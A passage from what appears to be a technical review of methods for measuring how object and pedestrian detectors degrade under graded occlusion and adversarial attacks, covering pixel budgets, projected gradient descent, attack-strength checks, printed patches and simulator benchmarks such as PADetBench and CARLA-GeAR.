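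Each band contains different pedestrians, so one band may have harder poses or backgrounds than another. The smallest band has 55 pedestrians, so a measured recall of 0.5 there has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way.

*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) avoids this problem by hiding progressively more of the same objects. It places a black rectangle inside each object's box and enlarges it from 0% to 80% of the box in steps of 10%. The model tested estimates which way an object faces, so the results are not detection rates, but the design would suit a detector. The share of estimates within 30 degrees of the truth fell slowly at first, from 79.8% with no coverage to 74.8% at 40%, then to 70.8% at 50%, 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%.

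The same model scored 63.0% on band L3 of OccludedPASCAL3D+, where 60–80% of the object is hidden, but 44.0% when the rectangle covered 70% of the box. The two tests use different occluders and measure occlusion on different scales. Because a box also contains background, a rectangle covering 70% of it may hide more than 70% of the object. A tester who treats "70% hidden" as equivalent on both scales could misplace the drop level.

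Simulation allows exact control over what is hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) places a can among other objects in a simulated robot workspace and counts how many of the can's pixels remain visible. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of the confident detections from Grounding DINO, OWLv2 or SAM 3 landed on the can. Yet Grounding DINO's confidence had a correlation of 0.00 with visibility, compared with 0.45 for OWLv2 and 0.25 for SAM 3. A plot of Grounding DINO's confidence against the occluded fraction would look like perfect robustness. The score has to depend on where the box is. (Grounding DINO also did badly at level zero: its best box overlapped the fully visible can's box by only 0.32 on average, because it tended to enclose the whole cluster.)

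### Which part is hidden, and by what

On the body-part scale, the two legs together make up 36% of a pedestrian, and so do the head, upper torso and upper arms together. A pedestrian behind a low wall and one behind a shop awning can therefore have the same occluded fraction but different visible body parts.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, looked at the effect of individual joints. They ran eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. For each of 17 joints, they compared the miss rate (1 − recall) when the joint was hidden with the miss rate when it was visible. Hidden joints in the lower body raised the miss rate more than hidden joints in the upper body or head. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the results for two of the detectors were:

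| | ALFNet | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 34.1% | 5.6% |
| Increase with left hip hidden | 21.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Increase with left shoulder hidden | 15.7 points | 5.2 points |
| Increase with left eye hidden | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |

This doesn't show that hiding the legs is worse than hiding an equal area of the head and shoulders, because the occluded fraction was not held constant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted a joint as hidden even when the pedestrian's own body hid it, so an eye counted as hidden whenever the pedestrian faced away from the camera. The rest of the body may be in full view when an eye is hidden, whereas a hidden hip often means that a car or another person covers a large area.

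Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues came closer to holding it constant. They split the pedestrians in their images into 568 with a visible head and 252 without, and tested three detectors on both groups in each band. Detection declined with occlusion in both groups, and they concluded that the detectors were not biased towards visible heads. The shared decline is weak evidence for this, because detection could decline in both groups and still be much lower in one. A better test would cover a pedestrian's legs, then the same pedestrian's head and shoulders instead, hiding an equal area each time.

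An occlusion test should report results for each direction separately, because real occluders hide some parts of the body more often than others. Dollár and colleagues divided the body into a grid and found 126 possible patterns of visible cells, of which seven accounted for nearly 97% of occlusions. Most occluded pedestrians were hidden from below or from the side. If a tester places occluders at random and averages the results, the average will give hidden heads far more weight than their frequency on the street warrants.

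Crowding adds a difficulty that the occluded fraction doesn't measure. When one pedestrian stands partly behind another, their whole-body boxes can overlap as much as two boxes around the same person. If the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6, non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them even if the model found both people. A van that hid the same part of the second pedestrian would not cause this error.

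The number of people in an image is by itself a poor measure of crowding. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), a small detector designed for crowds, had a recall of 71.3% on CrowdHuman, which has about 23 people per image, and 52.9% on CityPersons, which has about seven. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, including the size of the people. For each pedestrian, a tester can record the largest IoU between that person's whole-body box and a neighbour's, then compare pedestrians with the same occluded fraction but different overlaps.

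### Real, pasted and simulated occluders

Real occluders have the right shadows, edges and positions, but heavily hidden objects are scarce, and the mask of the whole object has to be estimated. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which tests classifiers, sorts vehicles from COCO by how much of each is hidden. It has 2,036 images with no occlusion, 768 at 20–40%, 306 at 40–60% and 73 at 60–80%. The vehicles also differ from band to band. Keeping the scene the same requires photographing it with and without the occluder, which is feasible for a parked car but hard for a moving crowd.

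Pasting solves both problems, because the tester starts with an unobstructed object whose full mask is known and covers as much of it as each level requires. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues obtained the two masks by running a segmentation model on the image before and after pasting. Subtracting the occluder's pixels from the original mask is safer, since the occlusion may make the model's second mask wrong. Each level should also hide everything that the previous level hid, so that a head hidden at 40% doesn't reappear at 50%.

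However, a detector may react to the pasted material as well as to the missing parts. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* therefore separates white boxes, noise, textured boxes and natural objects within each band. An attacker's patch is also an occluder, so the matched control must cover the same area. An occluder can also hide an object's surroundings. *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) crosses three bands for the hidden share of a vehicle (20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80%) with three for the hidden share of its surroundings (0–20%, 20–40% and 40–60%). The nine resulting conditions let a tester see whether a detector misses a car because the car's features are hidden or because the road around it is.

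A simulator gives exact masks and can render the occluder's shadow and place the occluder at the right depth, but every image is synthetic, including the unoccluded ones at level zero. The most useful check on pasted or simulated occluders is a small set of real image pairs, photographed with and without an occluder that hides a similar fraction of the object. If occlusion reduces the detector's performance by about the same amount in the real and artificial sets, the larger artificial set is more credible.

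### Whole-object boxes and visible-part boxes

A ground-truth box can enclose the whole pedestrian, including the hidden part, or only the visible part. COCO's boxes enclose the visible part, and KITTI's enclose the whole object. CityPersons, Caltech Pedestrian and CrowdHuman provide both kinds of box.

Scoring detections against whole-body boxes can lower recall even when the detector finds the pedestrian. Suppose the whole-body box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a wall hides the bottom 40%. A detector trained on visible parts outputs a perfect box around the visible 40 × 60 pixels. Its IoU with the whole-body box is 2,400/4,000 = 0.6. If the wall hides 60%, an equally perfect box has an IoU of 0.4, which counts as a miss under the common threshold of 0.5.

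If a predicted box exactly fits the visible part of an object, its IoU with the full box equals the share of the full box that is visible. Recall therefore drops sharply once more than 50% of the full box is hidden if the required IoU is 0.5, or more than 25% if it is 0.75. AP averaged over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95 declines earlier and more gradually. For example, when 20% is hidden, the predicted box meets only seven of the ten requirements.

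This mismatch probably affects some published curves. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues also tested their COCO-trained detectors on KITTI, where performance fell from "fully visible" to "partially occluded" to "difficult to see". They attribute part of this to distance and lighting, but the mismatch between COCO's visible-part boxes and KITTI's whole-object boxes would also lower scores as occlusion increased. In their own test set, true positives began to fall when objects were about 50% hidden, which is where a mismatch would produce a false drop at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They explain how they labelled occlusion levels but not whether the true boxes cover the whole object or only its visible part, so a mismatch may have contributed to this drop too.

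It may also exaggerate the effect of hidden legs in the experiment by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. Two of their YOLOv12 models were trained only on COCO, and a hidden ankle shortens a visible-part box while a hidden eye doesn't. But the pedestrian detectors ALFNet and Cascade R-CNN show a similar pattern, so shorter boxes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To measure the effect of mismatched training boxes, Zhang and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN once with boxes around the visible parts and once with their aligned whole-body boxes. They scored both versions on CityPersons pedestrians who were at most 35% hidden. The miss rate, averaged over a range of false-positive rates, was 22.5% for the version trained with visible-part boxes and 15.1% for the one trained with whole-body boxes. About 6.2 points of the difference came from the boxes and 1.2 from marking ambiguous regions to be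 ignored. The whole-body boxes also had a uniform shape, so the 6.2 points are not due only to including hidden body parts.

A benchmark should therefore store both kinds of box for every object and score each detector against the kind it was trained to produce. Also scoring it against the other kind takes almost no extra computing. If the drop level moves from 70% to 50% when only the ground-truth boxes change, the detector is still finding the pedestrians between those levels.

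### When a miss should not count

When too little of an object is visible, a miss is uninformative. The KITTI benchmark page notes that people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the hard category, which limits recall to about 98%. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, used software to flag suspicious KITTI labels and then inspected them by hand. Of 330 faults other than wrong classes and badly placed boxes, many were boxes with no visible object, often because something hid it completely. They didn't inspect the labels the software hadn't flagged, so there may be more.

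A limit based only on the occluded fraction treats near and distant pedestrians alike. With CityPersons' proportions, a pedestrian 200 pixels tall has a full box of 16,400 pixels, so 3,280 pixels are still visible when 80% of the box is occluded. At the same occlusion, a pedestrian 50 pixels tall has 205 visible pixels. The larger pedestrian may still show a recognisable arm and shoulder, while the smaller one may show a few blocks of colour. The limit should therefore include a minimum number of visible pixels as well as a maximum occluded fraction. Both should be set before any detector runs and preferably checked against what people can recognise.

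Objects beyond the limit should go into an ignore region, as CityPersons and KITTI do for people or objects that annotators can't label reliably. The software then counts neither a miss nor a detection there. Deleting the true box instead would turn a correct detection of the pedestrian into a false positive.

In a shared scene, the same pedestrians must also be scored at every level. As the occluded fraction rises, small pedestrians reach the pixel limit first. If the tester drops them level by level, the later levels contain mostly large, easily detected pedestrians, and recall can rise as occlusion increases. To avoid this, the tester can either end the main curve at the last level where every pedestrian is still within the limit or exclude the small ones from every level.

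## How is the strength of an attack graded?

Testers usually grade an attack by its budget, the limit on what the attacker may change. Unlike a fog setting, which more or less determines the foggy image, a budget allows many possible images, and a search algorithm chooses among them. Recall at a given budget therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as on the detector.

Five quantities can serve as levels:

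- the largest change to any single pixel value, written L∞
- the total change over the whole image, usually the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes
- the area of a patch as a share of the object
- the number of steps that the search takes
- the attacker's knowledge of the model

The size of the pixel changes and the area of the patch are budgets that limit how much the attacker can alter the scene. The number of steps measures the attacker's effort, and the attacker's knowledge determines which searches the attacker can run.

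### Pixel budgets

An ordinary image file stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 in L∞ lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 brightness steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. (Papers write it as a fraction because most software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.)

Two very different attacks can have almost the same L2 distance. A 640 × 480 colour image has 921,600 values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 8 produces an L2 distance of 8 × √921,600 = 7,680. Changing only the 4,800 values in a 40 × 40 square by 111 produces a distance of about 7,690. The first attack adds faint grain to the whole image and has an L∞ distance of 8, while the second adds a conspicuous square and has an L∞ distance of 111. A stated budget therefore has to include the type of distance.

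### How the attacker searches

For an L∞ budget ε, the attacker tries to solve

max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y).

Here x is the image, δ is the change to it, δᵢ is the size of the change to one pixel value, f is the detector, and y is the true boxes and classes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output gets further from the truth. Training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it.

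A detector's loss typically has three parts, which cover the class, the position of the box and whether a candidate box contains an object. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the error they are meant to cause, such as making objects vanish, giving them the wrong class or fabricating objects. This error has to suit the metric, because an attack that only fabricates objects may leave recall unchanged at any budget. A test of recall therefore needs an attack that makes objects vanish.

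Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search for L∞ budgets:

1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
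5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and "clip" is the fourth step. Suppose ε is 8, α is 2, and a value that was originally 120 starts at 125. If the gradient says "raise" twice, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, which the clipping reduces to 128. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs, because the same method is more often used to reduce a quantity.)

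### Budget and effort are different axes

More steps help the attacker find an image that the detector handles badly, but they don't enlarge the set of images the attacker may use. At a fixed budget, recall usually falls as the number of steps grows and then levels off. The response curve should use the recall at that plateau.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which tests image classifiers, plots accuracy against the perturbation budget and, separately, against the number of attack steps or queries to the model. If an attack with a given budget reduces one classifier's accuracy to zero in 10 steps and another's in 100, the second resists this attack for longer, but both have a worst-case accuracy of zero at that budget. The difference matters if queries cost the attacker money or attract attention.

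An attack run with too little effort makes a model look more robust than it is. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), an established attack needed a median L2 change of 3.24 to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, while a new attack needed only 1.15. A tester using only the older attack would have estimated that the typical change needed to fool the classifier was nearly three times as large.

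### Why the curve must not rise

A budget of 8/255 allows every change that 4/255 allows. An attacker with the larger budget can always reuse the image found with the smaller one, so true worst-case recall can stay level or fall as the budget grows, but it can't rise. (Natural variation has no such rule, since thick fog doesn't include thin fog as an option.)

If a measured curve rises as the budget grows, the search did worse with more freedom, which points to a weak or badly tuned attack. Poor tuning can also make the curve go flat. Ten steps of size 1/255 from the original image can't move any value by more than 10/255, so a tester who keeps the same ten steps at every level will see no change between budgets of 10/255 and 16/255, regardless of the detector.

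The rule also covers level zero, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Winter and colleagues retrained the detector YOLOv3 on images from EBAD, an attack that tries to make detectors predict the wrong classes, with ε at 50 brightness steps. The retrained detector had an mAP of 68.7 on unaltered images and 70.0 under EBAD with ε at 10. The worst-case mAP at ε = 10 can't be higher than 68.7, so EBAD did not find the worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that testing a model on the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness.

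Recall can also rise because PGD maximises the loss, and the image with the highest loss isn't always the one with the lowest recall. The tester can correct for this by keeping the worst result found for each scene at the current budget or any smaller one. The uncorrected curve is still worth keeping, because the corrected curve can't rise and so hides a bad search.

### Further checks on the attack

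A curve that falls at every level can still come from a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues list further checks, which they wrote for defended classifiers but which mostly carry over to detectors:

- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference.
- An attack with many steps should do more damage than one with a single step.
- At a very large budget, the attack should always succeed. With 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into uniform grey, so if the detector still finds pedestrians at that budget, the attack is broken.
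- Random noise of the same size should do less damage than the attack, even with 10,000 or more noise patterns per image.
- An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients should do less damage than one that does.

When an attack without gradients does more damage than a gradient-based one, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the gradients don't lead to them. For example, a detector might first round its input to a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

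Carlini and colleagues calculate that even a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

It also helps to run several attacks that work differently and keep the worst result for each image. Suppose ten images show one pedestrian each. One attack hides the pedestrian in images 1 to 5, and another hides it in images 4 to 8. Each attack alone reduces recall to 0.5, but an attacker who picks the better one for each image reduces recall to 0.2.

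If the system includes a defence, the attack has to adapt to it. Suppose engineers compress every image as a JPEG before it reaches the detector. A pattern optimised for the detector alone loses some of its fine detail in the compression, and recall recovers. An attacker who knows about the compression includes it in the search and looks for patterns that survive it. Because JPEG compression rounds values, the search needs a smooth approximation of it to get a useful gradient. If the defence is random, the search has to average over many random draws.

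Ordinary preprocessing can weaken an attack in the same way. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack computed directly on the detector DETR. DETR's mAP was 80.3 on unaltered images and 13.2 on attacked images at the size AFOG works with, but 66.6 after the attacked images were resized to their original dimensions. The last figure is weak evidence of DETR's worst case, because an attacker could include the resizing in the search.

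A stronger attack may exist even when the one used passes every check. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the whole curve instead of one budget, and treats any curve from a practical attack as an estimate. At least on the images tested, a better attack could only lower recall further, so the measured drop level is an upper limit on the true one.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send the model images and look at the output, and often computes the attack on a different model in the hope that the attack transfers. A grey-box attacker knows only some of the model's details, for example the architecture but not the weights.

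The categories of attacker knowledge can be ranked but have no unit, so a tester should draw a separate budget curve for each. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, because a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, while the reverse doesn't hold.

The difference can be large even between two implementations of the same detector. Winter and colleagues ran TOG, an older attack, on the implementation of YOLOv3 for which TOG's developers had computed it, and mAP fell from 78.7 to 1.9. On another implementation of YOLOv3, the same attack only reduced mAP from 75.8 to 59.5.

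### Published attacks on a common scale

Attacks are hard to compare from their original papers because the papers use different images, detectors and definitions of success. For example, EBAD counts a success when the detector gives the target a chosen wrong class with an IoU above 0.3, while another attack uses an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector.

Winter and colleagues tested four attacks against seven detectors trained on COCO, using the same photographs for each attack, the VOC2007 test set. EBAD and CAA are designed to make a detector misclassify objects. OSFD distorts the features that the detector extracts and can cause any kind of error. PhantomSponges adds the same pattern to every image to make the detector report objects that aren't there. No recent attack that makes detectors miss objects had published code, so the comparison doesn't include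 one and is of limited use for predicting worst-case recall.

The symbol ε limits the final change in EBAD but each step of the search in CAA. The table compares the stated ε with the average L∞ distance, in brightness steps, that Winter and colleagues measured, and with LPIPS, the feature-based measure also used for image corruptions.

| Attack | Stated ε | Measured L∞ | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
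| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 0.62 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7.0 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90.0 | 0.23 |

At "ε = 10", CAA therefore changes some pixel values four times as much as EBAD. A tester should measure the change in the finished image rather than rely on the ε setting.

Winter and colleagues argue that LPIPS reflects visibility better than L∞. Their impression is that attacks with an LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly visible and those above 0.3 leave visible marks, but they didn't test this with viewers. LPIPS also varies widely between images for the same attack. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13.

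One of their main examples is OSFD, which has the smallest L∞ distance but a higher LPIPS than EBAD at ε = 10. This comparison is less clear than it looks because they measured OSFD's L∞ at the size the attack works with, but its other distances after resizing the images to their original dimensions. Changing every value in a 500 × 375 photograph, a typical size for VOC2007, by 7 steps gives an L2 distance of 5,250, but OSFD's average was 8,256. Resizing probably caused much of the difference and may also have raised LPIPS.

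APloc measures localisation and CSR measures classification, so the two kinds of error can be graded separately. Under EBAD with ε = 30, YOLOv3's APloc fell by 19.5% and its CSR by 51.0%. Under OSFD, the falls were 93.5% and 70.2%. mAP fell by 74.5% under EBAD and 91.3% under OSFD, but the practical effects of the two attacks may differ, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a dog may still brake, while one that draws no box around the pedestrian may not.

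The budgets in this comparison are too large to locate a drop level. EBAD reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 75.8 to 22.0 at ε = 10, and then only to 19.3 at 30 and 18.1 at 50. Most of the drop happened by ε = 10, so a tester would need smaller budgets such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. OSFD reduced the same detector's mAP to 6.6 with a much smaller L∞ distance, so the values where EBAD levels off are not the worst case.

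Computing time limits how many levels of attack strength are practical to test. On one graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. At OSFD's speed, attacking 1,000 images at ten levels would take about five days.

### Transfer to transformer detectors

Most older detectors are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer detectors. The table shows how much of its mAP each detector lost. Each column heading gives the model on which the attack was computed.

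| Detector | mAP, unaltered | EBAD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 74.5% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 72.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 53.9% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 17.1% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 12.1% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | 89.6 | 4.5% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

The evidence that transformers have a general advantage is weak because it rests on DINO. DETR, also a transformer, lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD. Mask R-CNN, which uses a transformer to extract features in this test, lost 85.5% to the version computed on YOLOv3. EBAD also transferred poorly to YOLOX, which is convolutional, so the age or quality of the detector may matter as much as its architecture.

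DINO's largest loss, 40.2%, came from the attack computed on Mask R-CNN. Both models use feature extractors from the Swin family, which may explain why this version transferred better. In their discussion, Winter and colleagues give DINO's loss to OSFD as 27.3% and don't mention the higher figure.

None of these attacks used DINO's gradients, partly because the published code relies on older software that doesn't include DINO. The results show that DINO is fairly robust to attacks computed on other detectors, but not what budget a white-box attack would need to defeat it.

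### Patches

A pixel budget assumes that the attacker can edit the image between the camera and the detector. An attacker who can only alter the scene might print a patch, which can have any printable colour but covers a limited area. The patch's L∞ distance is often close to the maximum and is almost useless as a measure of its strength.

Patch area is the obvious replacement, but it can be measured as a share of the object or of the image. A patch 30 centimetres square covers about 8% of the bounding box around a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall, using CityPersons' proportions. That share stays the same at any distance, but the patch covers fewer pixels as the pedestrian gets farther away. It is about 35 pixels wide when the pedestrian is 200 pixels tall in the image, and about 9 pixels wide when the pedestrian is 50 pixels tall, which leaves little room for a pattern.

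Some patches don't touch the object at all. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, placed patches of 100 × 100 pixels in the corner of images of 416 × 416 pixels, where they covered 5.8% of the image and none of the people. They tested three kinds on YOLOv2. The AP for people, 76.1 without a patch, depended heavily on how they counted:

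| Patch | AP, counting false boxes on the patch | AP, ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Lee et al. | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| Saha et al. | 59.4 | 59.5 |

The patch by Lee et al. looks very damaging in one column and nearly harmless in the other, because it mostly makes the detector report objects on the patch itself. Only the patch by Saha et al. clearly prevented the detector from detecting people elsewhere in the image.

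That effect also depended on the detector's weights and the patch's position. When Labarbarie and colleagues used a YOLOv2 with different weights, the AP under the Saha patch returned to 75.6. Moving the patch to the opposite corner required a different set of images, on which AP was 75.9 with the patch and 80.0 without it. The patches had the same area throughout. These results are for one detector from 2016, and a patch optimised over many positions and models might be less sensitive to such changes.

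The rule that the curve can't rise needs care with patches. It holds if the larger patch covers the smaller one's position and the attacker may reproduce the original scene in the extra area. A single printed pattern for use on many people can't do this, because the extra area would have to match everyone's clothes. Worst-case recall could then rise with patch size, although this is unlikely for a patch on the body, since a larger one also hides more of the person. (Each patch size therefore needs its own matched control.)

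Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark because a patch's size, shape and realism can't be measured on the same scale as pixel distances. Outdoors, a patch's appearance also varies with printing, lighting and viewing angle, and a tester who simulates the patch has to choose a range for each. A workable scale varies the patch's area as a share of the object and fixes the position, permitted colours, viewing distances and attacker's knowledge in advance. The resulting drop level applies only to that combination of settings.

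## How are scenes built that serve both kinds of test?

To compare the effects of fog and an adversarial patch, a tester needs images of the same pedestrian in the same place with fog, with the patch, with both and with neither. Ordinary datasets rarely contain such sets of images, so testers edit photographs, render scenes in a simulator, or stage scenes in front of a real camera.

### Photographs, simulators and staged recordings

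| Source | What stays constant | What the tester can grade | What realism is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | Everything except the edit, including the true boxes | Darkness, blur, fog, pasted occluders, pixel changes, pasted patches | Side effects, such as headlights at dusk or shading on a patch |
| Simulator | Objects, positions, camera and traffic | Sun, fog, rain, distance, viewing angle, exact occlusion, patches and painted textures | Natural surfaces, camera behaviour, variety of places |
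| Staged recordings | Camera, site, dummies and parked vehicles, but not daylight or wind | Lamps, screens, distance, patch size, rain from sprinklers | Unposed behaviour, variety of places and people |

Altering photographs is the cheapest option, and it suits pixel attacks, which start from a finished image. DetecBench covers both corruptions and pixel-level attacks this way. However, the software changes only what its developers thought to include. For example, if a tester darkens a photograph of a midday street by three stops, the headlights stay off and the shadows stay sharp.

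Pasted patches have the same problem, because a flat square doesn't follow the folds of a jacket or darken in the shadow of a tree. Labarbarie and colleagues argued more broadly in 2022 that no published attack had both strongly affected surrounding objects and withstood changes in colour and geometry, in a realistic physical setting and without full knowledge of the model.

Photographs also differ in their conditions before the tester alters them. A street photographed at dusk is already dark at level zero, so darkening it by three stops leaves it much darker than a midday street at the same level. The tester can either use only clear daylight photographs or record how much light each one started with.

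In a simulator, a patch is part of the scene, so it turns with the pedestrian, falls into shadow and fades in fog. The simulator also supplies exact boxes and masks, and it can remove a van to reveal the pedestrian behind it. As with simulated occluders, the main drawback is that every image is artificial. In the appendix of a simulator benchmark described below, readers can try to tell its images from photographs, but images that look real to people can still be unusual inputs for a detector.

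Staged recordings use real light and a real lens. The tester can put a dummy at a marked distance, place boards in front of it and photograph it with and without a printed patch. Outdoors, however, the light changes as the clouds and sun move. If the tester takes all the unpatched photographs in the morning and all the patched ones in the afternoon, the change in light may look like an effect of the patch. It is better to take the unaltered, control and patched photographs within a few minutes of each other, in random order, and repeat the unaltered one at the end to measure any drift.

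Real photographs of printed patches are of limited use unless the same scenes are also photographed without the patch. Every image in the public dataset APRICOT contains a patch, so a missed pedestrian could be due to the patch, the distance or poor light.

### PADetBench

The closest existing design to a shared scene for both kinds of test is *PADetBench* (2024), by Lian, Pan and colleagues. It uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test physical attacks, which change an object's surface before the camera records it. For each attack, the software renders every combination of:

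- 3 objects
- 10 weather conditions
- 2 altitude angles, which set how high the camera looks from
- 8 azimuth angles, which set the side of the object it sees
- 5 distances
- 3 positions in the simulated town

This makes 3 × 10 × 2 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 7,200 images. The software renders the same 7,200 views for each of the 20 attacks, 8 on vehicles and 12 on pedestrians, and for each control set. Vehicles and pedestrians each have two control sets, one clean and one in which random noise replaces the attack pattern. This gives 24 sets and 172,800 images in all.

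Lian and colleagues ran 48 detectors on these images, all trained on COCO and none newer than 2023. Average recall fell by up to 50% for vehicles and by less than 20% for pedestrians. The strongest vehicle attack was ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern optimised for many viewing directions. Its attack success rate, which compares average recall with and without the attack, exceeded 70% on some detectors.

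The noise control changes how these results look. The appendix lists four detection scores for each detector, each between 0 and 1. Averaged over the 48 detectors, the score listed first is:

| Vehicle surface | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.83 |
| 3D2Fool | 0.70 |
| FCA | 0.64 |
| APPA | 0.63 |
| RPAU | 0.60 |
| DTA | 0.58 |
| Random noise | 0.58 |
| POOPatch | 0.51 |
| CAMOU | 0.47 |
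| ACTIVE | 0.39 |

Five of the eight attacks did no more damage than random noise. Even for ACTIVE, noise alone produced 0.25 of the 0.44 fall in score, or over half. On the third score listed, unaltered vehicles get 0.94, vehicles with noise 0.82 and vehicles with ACTIVE 0.68, so noise produced just under half of that fall.

Detectors differ widely. YOLOv8 scored 0.93 on unaltered vehicles, 0.79 with noise and 0.76 with ACTIVE, so the optimised pattern lowered its score only slightly more than noise did. Faster R-CNN fell from 0.77 to 0.38 with noise and 0.14 with ACTIVE. DETR fell from 0.64 to 0.11 with noise alone, which suggests that it performs poorly on vehicles with any unusual paintwork.

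The control is imperfect because the same noise set is used for every vehicle attack, even though some attacks camouflage the whole vehicle and others are patches that cover only part of it. If a patch does less damage than noise over the whole car, its smaller area may be the reason.

For pedestrians, the first score averaged 0.50 without alteration, 0.49 with noise and 0.36 with AdvTexture, the strongest attack. The patch from the surveillance-camera experiment, which hid most people from YOLOv2 in 2019, reduced the average only to 0.43. Some attacks raised scores. DyHead, for example, scored 0.47 on unaltered pedestrians and 0.50 on pedestrians wearing a pattern called LAP. Lian and colleagues suggest that an eye-catching pattern may draw more attention than the pedestrian does.

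They attribute the gap between vehicles and pedestrians to how the patterns were made. The stronger vehicle attacks were optimised for three-dimensional objects, while most of the pedestrian attacks are flat patches that work from certain directions. This is plausible, but the pedestrian scores also started much lower, so they had less room to fall.

These tests don't measure worst-case performance. The patterns came from earlier papers and had mostly been optimised against older models. 3D2Fool and POOPatch were made for networks that estimate distance, not for detectors. An attacker who optimised a pattern against YOLOv8 itself might do far more damage than ACTIVE did.

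Lian and colleagues also varied weather, distance, viewing angle and place in separate sets of about 100 images. They concluded that physical conditions easily sway an attack's effect. Across the six small vehicle sets in the appendix, Faster R-CNN's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.77 under ACTIVE and from 0.85 to 1.00 on unaltered vehicles. In their discussion, they don't separate how much of this variation comes from weather or distance making the vehicle harder to see and how much comes from those conditions changing the pattern's power.

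The full set of images could help to answer that question, because every weather condition appears with and without every attack, in 720 images each. But the ten weather conditions do not form a single graded scale, and each attack is either present or absent. *PADetBench* therefore provides shared scenes but cannot be used to measure how detection changes with attack strength. Lian and colleagues have since extended it to 23 attacks, and a journal version appeared in November 2025.

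### Patches on billboards

CARLA-GeAR tests attacks that don't touch the objects they are meant to affect. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset Generator for a Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness*, used it to put patches on roadside billboards or the back of a truck. A simulated car with a camera then appears at various distances, among random traffic. The tool covers four vision tasks, including object detection with Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. (The DCI dataset, from 2023, also uses CARLA, but for attacks on vehicles.)

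To make a patch, the software collects 100 images around an empty billboard and uses them to optimise a pattern. It then renders the finished patch in a separate test set. All test sets share a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so the traffic and camera positions are the same and only the patch differs. The control sets have a random patch or no patch.

Nesti and colleagues tried five weather presets: clear and cloudy noon, clear and cloudy sunset, and light rain. The weather had little influence on the attacks. However, the researchers deliberately left out night, fog, heavy rain and puddles, which were outside the networks' training data, so the result doesn't show how severe conditions affect the attacks. A benchmark for finding the level at which performance drops needs to include those conditions.

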